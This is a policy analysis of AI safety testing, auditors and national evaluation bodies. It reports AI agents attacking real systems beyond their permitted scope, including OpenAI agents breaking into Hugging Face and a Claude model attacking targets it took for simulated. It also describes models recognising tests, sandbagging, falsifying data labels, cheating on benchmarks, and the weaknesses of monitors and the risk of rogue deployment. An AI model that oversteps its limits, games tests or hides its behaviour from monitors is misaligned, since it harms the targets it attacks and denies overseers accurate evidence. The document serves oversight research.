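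An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In August, a fourth incident turned up among transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A meaningful rate of misconduct depends on how many chances the models had to attack someone, and only a planned test provides that number. Dividing seven runs by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because most of those runs probably never gave the model such a chance.

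### Whether earlier tests had foreseen the attacks

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not reveal misconduct this severe. The tests had found milder forms: Mythos Preview had searched for login credentials without permission, and Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business after describing it as unethical. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real. UK AISI had not expected attacks this extensive and severe. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

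By March 2026 the private evaluator Irregular had set up a fictional company in which agents did routine work such as researching documents and maintaining backups. In some situations the agents turned to offensive hacking, although their jobs had nothing to do with it. A reader of these results could have predicted that agents would sometimes attack systems without permission, but not which model would do so, in what kind of test, or how far it would go.

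Since the incidents, developers have built tests that reproduce them. In Anthropic's replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. OpenAI developed its honeypot test after the attack on Hugging Face and recorded a rate of 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, the chance that five independent runs would all miss the problem is less than 2%. A very small test could therefore have given a warning if someone had thought of the right situation beforehand. This is easier to say in hindsight, because OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest tasks and both companies knew what to look for.

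Running the existing tests more times would probably not have helped much. UK AISI found past incidents valuable for designing its test of GPT-6 Astra, but it calls how to detect new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

### When the test is the danger

A dangerous-capability test combines many of the conditions that make an attack likely. Testers give the agent an offensive goal, remove its safeguards and choose tasks at the edge of its ability. Then they repeat the test many times, so even rare misconduct has a good chance of occurring. UK AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions.

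Isolating tests from the internet can prevent much of the harm. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off as intended. UK AISI has tightened its controls, and it now requires staff to justify internet access and checks that tasks have a permitted solution. OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for higher-risk work.

Testers will still make mistakes. UK AISI had disabled internet access when the two Astra models took over the Zero Energy range, as Mathur reports, but a misconfiguration again gave the models more access than intended. This time the error spoiled part of the measurement but did not put outsiders at risk. Containment has to work even when the tester has made a setup error and the model tries to get out.

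However, an isolated agent has to work with a simulated internet, or with none, and a simulation contains clues that it is not real. UK AISI's supply-chain test could not hurt anybody, but it did not show whether GPT-6 Astra attacked because of clues that the attack was harmless.

### Evaluation awareness

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's chain of thought mentions that it may be in a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and OpenAI reported that this rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. In 2026 Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and found such mentions in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The rate for GPT-6 Astra rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. The two results at the high setting can be compared with each other,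 but not with the 2025 figures, because the tests differed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's next system card, that OpenAI saw still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

A simple calculation shows how much a model's awareness of being tested could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it does not recognise the test and never when it does. If it recognises the test in a share *a* of runs, testers will observe a rate of (1 − *a*) × *r*. The true rate, *r*, is therefore twice the observed rate when *a* is 50% and a hundred times the observed rate when *a* is 99%.

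Stated test awareness of around 50% would therefore be tolerable if the model always wrote down when it recognised a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody has a reliable measure of how often that happens. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

In Apollo's simulated research project, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because testing lasted only three days and the model showed a high rate of awareness that it was being tested.

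#### Making tests more convincing

Testers can try to make a test harder for the model to recognise as a test. For its 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI took real requests from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had the new model continue from there with simulated tools. When a judge model had to pick the original from a pair of transcripts, it chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

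GPT-6 Astra still said it suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had said so. On the remaining tasks, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. Stated awareness of being tested thus does not explain its advantage, but unstated awareness could. The remaining tasks may also offer less temptation, if models are most suspicious of scenarios with an obvious chance to misbehave.

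Hiding the tester's identity is also difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside one of the institute's test environments. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A capable model could use similar clues to recognise a government test.

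Another method is to change the evidence the model sees and check whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with the Mythos 5 incident by restarting the model from points in the transcript. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic had said that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now regrets relying so heavily on the model's own statements.

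This method gives better evidence than reading the chain of thought, because it tests what would have changed the outcome. But it needs a known episode to start from, so it is more useful for explaining an incident than for predicting the next one. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal activity gave weak evidence for the same conclusion. Together these methods restore a fair amount of confidence in comparisons between models on the same tasks, but much less in the rates themselves.

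### Deliberate underperformance

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also spoil capability tests. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might do badly on purpose (sandbagging), and officials could then mistake it for a weak model. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so in ways that monitors built to detect sandbagging missed. This does not show that the model underperforms without being told to.

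Proving that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would be hard. A model that makes a deliberate mistake takes the same actions as one that doesn't know the answer, so testers depend on the chain of thought to tell them apart. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra sandbagged on biology tests, because its scores on some of them fell slightly and outside testers reached conflicting results. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. Sandbagging could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary variation between tests that measure different skills. A fall in scores is a reason to investigate, for example by training the model further on the task to see whether the missing skill suddenly appears.

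### What a low rate supports

A low observed rate is useful evidence about situations like those in the test. None of the 54,218 simulated coding tasks led to a flag at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for misconduct that is part of a broader plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate on such tasks is probably below one in 18,000. That figure is useful to a company deciding whether to let its programmers use the model. Testers can also use low rates to check whether a new version behaves worse than the last one in the same situation.

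A claim that the model is aligned is much broader. It means that the model acts as its developers and users intend across the situations it will meet, including when nobody is checking. One model might always respect its limits, while another respects them only when it suspects a test. If the second model recognises every test, both will show zero violations, and running more tests will not distinguish them.

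A low rate can be misleading even if the model is not that calculating. The model may behave well in every situation that testers thought of and badly in one they missed, as Anthropic's models did. OpenAI makes a similar point about its honeypot test, which covered only two planted services during unusually hard exercises. Developers can also train later models on the failures that a test exposed. Those models may then learn to respect limits in general, or only how to behave in that kind of test, and testers cannot tell which by repeating the same test. OpenAI built several of its tests after GPT-6 Astra had finished training, partly for this reason.

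High rates are easier to interpret. If a model attacks an out-of-scope target even a few times, testers know that it will do so under some conditions, and they can look for the cause. A low rate makes monitoring after release more important, because the model will then encounter situations that no tester chose. OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for misconduct, but such monitoring also has weaknesses. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the behaviour disclosed in July, the live blocking monitors caught it reliably. However, a monitor that reviewed the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the target as a simulation.

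## Evaluators outside government and how they work with it

Developers rely on monitors to catch misconduct that tests miss, and outsiders have begun to test the monitors too. An employee of METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Updates* reported on 22 October 2026 that they had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic by March, and no law required either company to give them access.

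METR is a third-party evaluator, meaning that it tests models but is neither a developer nor a government body. A few such organisations now see more of AI companies' internal workings than any government body has publicly reported seeing.

### Who they are and who pays them

| Evaluator | Main subject | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous agents and loss of control | Donations, some of them from UK AISI |
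| Apollo Research | Models that covertly work against their developers | Grants and work for developers |
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Hacking | Investors and AI companies |
| SecureBio | Biological misuse | Mostly grants |
| Epoch AI | General ability and trends in AI | Grants and commissioned work |
| Scale AI | Benchmarks in many subjects | Sales to AI developers and other customers |
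| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | Standards for audits | Donations |

METR has the strictest published funding rules. It takes no payment for its risk assessments and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from those companies. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly seven times what the Commerce centre reportedly gets in a year.

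Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies they assess. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open about this. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. A benchmark can still be sound under such an arrangement, but readers need to know about these ties before using the scores to compare Meta or OpenAI with a rival.

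According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on a favourable result. That rules out the most direct kind of influence, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid annoying OpenAI.

### Advantages on each side

Government and outside evaluators both need the developer's consent to examine a closed model before release. METR's *Featured Research* lists 15 evaluations of particular models or groups of models. The developers cooperated in 12, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights are public. The Commerce centre's published comparisons follow a similar pattern.

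Private evaluators have had deeper access to the companies, with the companies' consent. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). A test scheduled around a product launch could miss this danger, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it.

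Government testers have classified knowledge and staff cleared to use it. They are also easier to trust with trade secrets in one respect, because a federal employee who leaks them can face criminal charges. A private evaluator promises confidentiality by contract and has to build its own defences. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by code name. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive.

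Private researchers have less legal protection when they test without permission. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose their account or be threatened with legal action. GAO could pose as an ordinary customer on behalf of Congress, but a non-profit that did the same might have trouble negotiating early access to the developer's next model.

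A private body can usually pay more, because it isn't bound by the federal salary scale, and hire faster, because most of its staff need no security clearance. It can also change its plans without consulting several agencies. But the speed of an evaluation depends largely on the developer. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was too short for a long study even with more staff.

Government and private evaluators both vary in how freely they can publish. White House officials reportedly told the Commerce centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, while UK AISI has continued to publish results that embarrassed developers and, in August, itself. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that it had seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without consent, so what the evaluator can publish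 depends heavily on what the developer calls confidential.

### Two tests of one model

Officials are sometimes reassured when both a government institute and an independent group have tested a model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a good case for judging how much reassurance such testing should give.

UK AISI tried to defeat GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute internal policies, prototypes, versions with some protections removed and access to its monitoring models' chain of thought, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The two teams met weekly. METR tested whether GPT-5 could work alone for long enough to be dangerous, for example by speeding up AI research or evading its developer. It estimated that the model completed half of the software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes, and judged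 that these kinds of catastrophic risk were unlikely.

The two results are compatible because they have almost nothing in common, so neither could confirm the other. If METR's estimate had been far too low, for example, UK AISI's attacks on the biology filters would not have revealed the mistake.

In this case, the public learned more from METR, a private evaluator, than from UK AISI, a government body. METR published its methods and numbers, although OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report first. UK AISI's findings on GPT-5 became public largely through OpenAI's account, which gives no success rates.

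Some other tests of GPT-5 covered more similar subjects. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside assessments of hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. The Commerce centre later tested GPT-5 on Cybench's hacking challenges. But the testers used different tasks and set-ups, so a disagreement between their results would have been hard to interpret.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to a check on UK AISI's findings. Irregular tested the model against the kind of defences that were missing from the network in UK AISI's Zero Energy experiment. It did not repeat that experiment, but its result was less alarming and qualifies UK AISI's.

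A proper replication would use the same tasks and budget on the same version of the model. The version matters because testers may receive several. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors, including the American and British institutes, METR and Apollo, had received early checkpoints of o3 and the final candidates for launch. Two teams could therefore both be right if one found a fault in an early checkpoint and the other could not find it in the final model.

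### Research agreements and joint exercises

Scale AI's agreement with the Commerce centre lets the government choose a subject while the company does much of the work of building the test. The resulting chemistry benchmark, DualChem, appeared 20 months after the partners announced their agreement. New models come out faster than that, but the questions can be reused on each one.

The centre's agreement with OpenMined, which NIST lists among its notices, addresses how to test a model when the developer does not want to share its weights and the government does not want to share classified questions. One solution is to put both on a protected computer whose contents neither side can read. The computer runs the questions through the model and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as the total score.

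The drawback of withholding the full logs is that testers learn a lot from them. The Commerce centre found cheating on Cybench by reading logs, and a total score would have hidden it. The two sides could agree to release a sample of answers, or to let a cleared person inspect the logs inside the protected system, but either option would expose something one side wanted to protect.

Governments also test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have held several joint exercises. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the work on cyber tasks. The participants worked in several languages. They wanted to improve their testing methods, so they did not use the results to rank models.

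Joint testing exercises can reveal errors that a single institute would miss. When two teams run nominally the same test and get different scores, they can compare settings until they find the cause. The unexplained change in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score between two of the Commerce centre's reports should be investigated this way. Joint exercises also let a small country contribute a specialist or knowledge of a language without building its own testing programme.

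### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, as they explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together through an unauthorised message board.

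The 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the outsiders to events from 7 to 13 July. Redwood's copy of the report gives a longer period, 26 June to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues are the better source on their own scope. They state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

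That statement is useful because readers could otherwise only guess what was missing. But the investigators could not make up for the short visit or pursue causes outside the agreed dates. Commenters on the report's LessWrong page praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms, and one wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The board can demand evidence, whereas METR had to accept what OpenAI offered or decline to investigate.

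In July, METR had proposed a broader response. It wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigations would look for the "motives" behind the incidents and the training that produced those motives. METR later began investigating Anthropic's incidents as well.

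### What became of the embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, ask staff about anything odd and check the company's public statements against its records. METR's earlier arrangements were much looser. In 2024 it described its early work with the companies as informal pilots and wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no formal commitments on access.

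The promises led to negotiations over publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The companies also discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its talks, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports.

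Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance but cannot veto METR's findings. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

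METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow studies and need approval to publish. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These ties are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists independence from the developer among the things an evaluator needs. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the developer.

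OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four narrower studies:

- Apollo will have a team of six for four months, to assess whether training rewards models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
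- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the studies worthwhile, but describes the access as "nothing like employee level". None of the four partners is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

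The limits in Apollo's terms with OpenAI could affect what it learns and publishes. Its researchers may speak freely only with approved employees. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, the logs for that week are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story. Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and that this weakened its conclusions, but readers might never learn that the monitor was off.

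Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dismissals give colleagues who read about them a reason to say less to evaluators.

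Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has begun something useful that falls well short of what Altman promised. It is too early to judge the results. In October and November, METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had already been reviewing such reports for a year, so these reviews do not show what the laptops and desks have added. Counted from the signing, Apollo's four-month period and Transluce's six-week period had not ended by early December.

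### What an audit adds

An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard and may use evaluations as evidence. The auditor needs records that the public cannot see, such as test logs, minutes of release decisions and incident reports.

Suppose a company claims that its monitor catches 95% of serious misconduct and that staff review every alarm within a day. An evaluator could stage misconduct and count how often the monitor catches it. An auditor would also draw a random sample of real alarms and check how staff handled each one. If staff had reviewed all 60 alarms in a sample on time, the auditor could use the 3/*n* rule to conclude, with 95% confidence, that staff missed the deadline for less than about 5% of the alarms on the company's list. The auditor would then have to check that the list was complete, because a company could pass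 by deleting alarms that would count against it.

By this definition, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are close to audits, because METR examines the company's argument as well as its model. Most of the OpenAI studies are evaluations carried out from inside. Transluce's study is a partial exception, and its second stage, planned for 2027, should cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

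On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and because the pledge says "or", a company could hire a firm to run a week of tests on one model and claim to have kept it without anyone examining how the company decides on releases. OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November agreements.

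State lawmakers have tried to give audits a basis in law. Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of large frontier developers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. In its original form, it also offered developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

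These approaches solve different parts of the problem. If audits are mandatory, a developer can't refuse one but may still shop for a lenient auditor. A register helps expose bad auditors but doesn't make anyone hire a good one. Legal protection for certified models would give developers a strong reason to take part, but it would also make careless certification more damaging, because people harmed by a certified model might find it harder to win compensation.

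### Whether to leave testing to private bodies

Private testing has a better record than one might expect of a voluntary arrangement. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and, two months later, its report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still signed another agreement with METR in November. Evidently an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings and be invited back, at least if it is as well known as METR and does not need the developer's money.

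Private bodies also offer some protection against political interference. One official can order a government centre to stop publishing, but would find it much harder to silence half a dozen organisations with separate funders, some of them abroad. Private bodies can also check the government's work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The paper recommends independent assessors who take no money from developers.

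The main argument against relying on private evaluators is that the developer chooses them. It also chooses the models, the dates and often the questions, and can end the arrangement when it likes. METR's new agreement with OpenAI is narrower than the survey of misconduct METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. A company can also refuse outside evaluation altogether, and the least careful company may have the strongest reason to do so.

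The field is also small. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and METR had about 20 employees in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Its list of technical staff has grown since, but evaluators still draw on much the same pool of people and donors. If they share a mistaken idea about where the danger lies, adding another evaluator will not correct it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem is that nobody has settled who should pay for this work.

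Private evaluators look like a strong addition to government testing, but not a good replacement for it. They have been more persistent and open than the Commerce centre this year, but they cannot use classified knowledge or require anyone to submit a model. The centre cannot require submission either, though Congress could more readily give that power to the centre than to a charity.

### What government testing could do for auditors

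The buyer of an audit can hardly tell a good auditor from a bad one. A government could help by testing auditors on models with known faults. It might train a small model to hide a particular skill or misbehave in one rare situation, then ask each auditor to find the fault. An auditor that misses a planted fault may still be good at other work, but its clean report on a real model should count for less. The government would have to make new models regularly, because auditors would learn the old faults.

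Accreditation could build on such tests. NIST already runs a programme that accredits laboratories in other fields. An accredited AI auditor might have to show that it can keep secrets, disclose its income from developers and pass the reference tests. But officials might fix the methods too early. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that in 2025 UK AISI criticised studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. An accreditation scheme written a year earlier might have required auditors to use methods with those weaknesses. Instead of prescribing methods, it would be safer to require auditors to disclose details such as the exact claim a test is meant to support and the set-up used, which OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* also recommends for evaluation reports.

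Spot checks would take less work than repeating every test. If one audit in ten contained a serious error that a second test would reveal, repeating 20 audits chosen at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^20). Repeating only five would have a 41% chance. Because there are few frontier developers, a government would probably have to check individual findings within audits to make as many as 20 checks. It would also need the developer to keep the version of the model that the auditor tested and let officials test it.

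## Ways to organise a national evaluation function

Spot checks on auditors would need an office with money, access to models and someone prepared to act on its findings. Governments have set up such offices in different ways. Britain has a well-funded institute without legal powers, the European Union has legal powers, and the United States divides the work between a small civilian centre and a classified process. The set-up affects both the quality of the test evidence and what officials can do with it, but no set-up removes every weakness.

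### Six choices

The agency that houses the testers largely determines what they know. A security agency can make a cyber test more realistic, while a standards body such as NIST can more easily publish its methods. But every agency has a conflict of interest. Commerce promotes American industry, which is awkward when it compares American models with Chinese ones. The security agencies are customers for the models they would judge. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The White House has people who can act on a result, but some people there may want to suppress it. Three of the Commerce centre's senior officials were due to move there, according to a story in The Information that Reuters relayed. Moving the testers to a different agency also doesn't make a model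 less likely to recognise a test.

Submission can be voluntary or compulsory. Under a voluntary scheme, developers decide which models testers see and when. A legal duty can remove that discretion by requiring every developer to submit the final version and by setting a minimum testing period, but it cannot easily produce the close cooperation that UK AISI had from OpenAI. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray expect developers who stay out of a popular voluntary scheme to face informal pressure to join, so the difference between the two schemes may be smaller in practice. Under either scheme, testers may fail to draw out an ability that the model has.

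A third choice is whether the body that sets the standard also judges models against it. Ropes & Gray and the think tank IAPS both read Executive Order 14409 as letting the NSA director rule on individual models, using a classified threshold. A secret threshold is harder for developers to game, but it also leaves them unsure whether their model is covered. If a second body applied a written standard, it could catch the first one's mistakes, but not if both share a mistaken idea of where the danger lies.

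The budget determines how many experts the testers can employ and how soon they can replace tests that models have outgrown. Computing can be a small part of the expense. GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's Zero Energy network cost $429, so 50 runs would cost about $21,000, whereas building the network took five months. More money would not shorten the weeks that novices need to learn laboratory work. Funding evaluators through a public budget or a levy on all large developers would spare them from depending on the company they assess, though politicians can cut a public budget.

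The fifth choice is what to publish. An agency can disclose budgets, numbers of runs and known faults but keep the tasks secret, so that outsiders can check its work and the tasks can still be used to test later models. These disclosures do not show how a model would behave in situations that nobody tested.

The last choice is what follows a bad result, such as a private warning, a public report, a fine or a ban. Harsher consequences make errors more serious without improving the evidence. Suppose a law blocks the release of any model that completes a simulated attack in at least half of its test runs. With ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of being blocked, and a model with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of being allowed. With 50 runs, these chances fall to 10% and 6%. More runs cannot correct for developers training a model specifically for the test,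 which they have more reason to do when a failure could block its release.

### Arrangements already in use

| Evaluator | Can a developer refuse? | Who judges the model | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce centre | Yes | The centre's staff, with help from other agencies | The developer |
| UK AISI | Yes | The institute's staff | The developer |
| NSA-led classified process | Yes | Security officials | The developer, and agencies that defend networks |
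| EU AI Office | No, once the office requests access | The office or experts it appoints | The developer and the European Commission |

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister and is no more independent in law than the Commerce centre. Its advantage is its budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the centre's, according to Associated Press figures. With this money it has tested protocols in a laboratory, helped to run the study that compared AI with elite debaters and built its own attack ranges. The Commerce centre's published reports rest mainly on benchmarks. The smaller budget is the obvious explanation, although some of the centre's unpublished work may be more ambitious.

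UK AISI also publishes regularly, including about its own mistakes. But when Anthropic decided to give it Claude Mythos 5.1 only after release, the institute could not legally require earlier access, and a larger budget would not have helped.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission stronger powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. Since August 2026 the office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the law, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The office can demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine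 a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers help the AI Office deal with a developer that refuses to cooperate. They do not create a government test before release, because providers of the most powerful models must evaluate the models themselves and the office steps in only when it sees a reason. The office also needs staff who can find what a company missed. It has had the powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how well it uses them.

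The classified American process is probably the best of the four at finding out what a model could do to real software, and the hardest for outsiders to check. It is most useful for defence, since agencies that know what a model can do can repair their systems before criminals get a similar one. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies taking part may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. Such questions could improve the tests, but they also give secretive companies a reason not to take part.

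### The comparison with crash tests

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. The agency buys many of its test cars from dealers so that it tests what the public drives. This approach would suit AI, and GAO's investigators did something similar when they used chatbots as ordinary customers. Legal powers like the agency's, which include ordering a recall, would also suit AI.

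Under the American crash-testing system, however, carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet the federal standards, and the agency checks a selection afterwards, so the system is not a precedent for approving products before sale. The licensing of new medicines is a closer parallel for approval before release.

The comparison also fails on measurement, because crash engineers have an agreed formula for estimating injury and AI evaluators do not. For the head, engineers take the average acceleration *a* (in multiples of gravity) over a short interval *t* (in seconds), and calculate *a*^2.5 × *t* for the interval that gives the highest result. The American limit for an adult dummy is 700, over intervals of up to 15 milliseconds. An average of 60 *g* for 15 milliseconds scores about 420 and passes, while 80 *g* scores about 860 and fails. Researchers based the measure on experiments with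 cadavers and animals. Without a comparable formula for converting "11 of 11 runs on a simulated network" into expected damage, an official who set a limit on such results would be making a political judgement.

A car's structure also changes little after sale, even if its software is updated, whereas a model can change soon after its test. Crash testers don't have to worry that a car will perform better because it is being tested. Emissions testers did have this problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected official tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is monitoring models after release, but their bad behaviour is much harder to measure than exhaust.

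### A legal basis and a larger budget for the centre

Congress has never formally authorised the Commerce centre, so each Commerce Secretary can redirect it. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would have written the centre into law. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the centre's current allocation and slightly more than UK AISI's budget.

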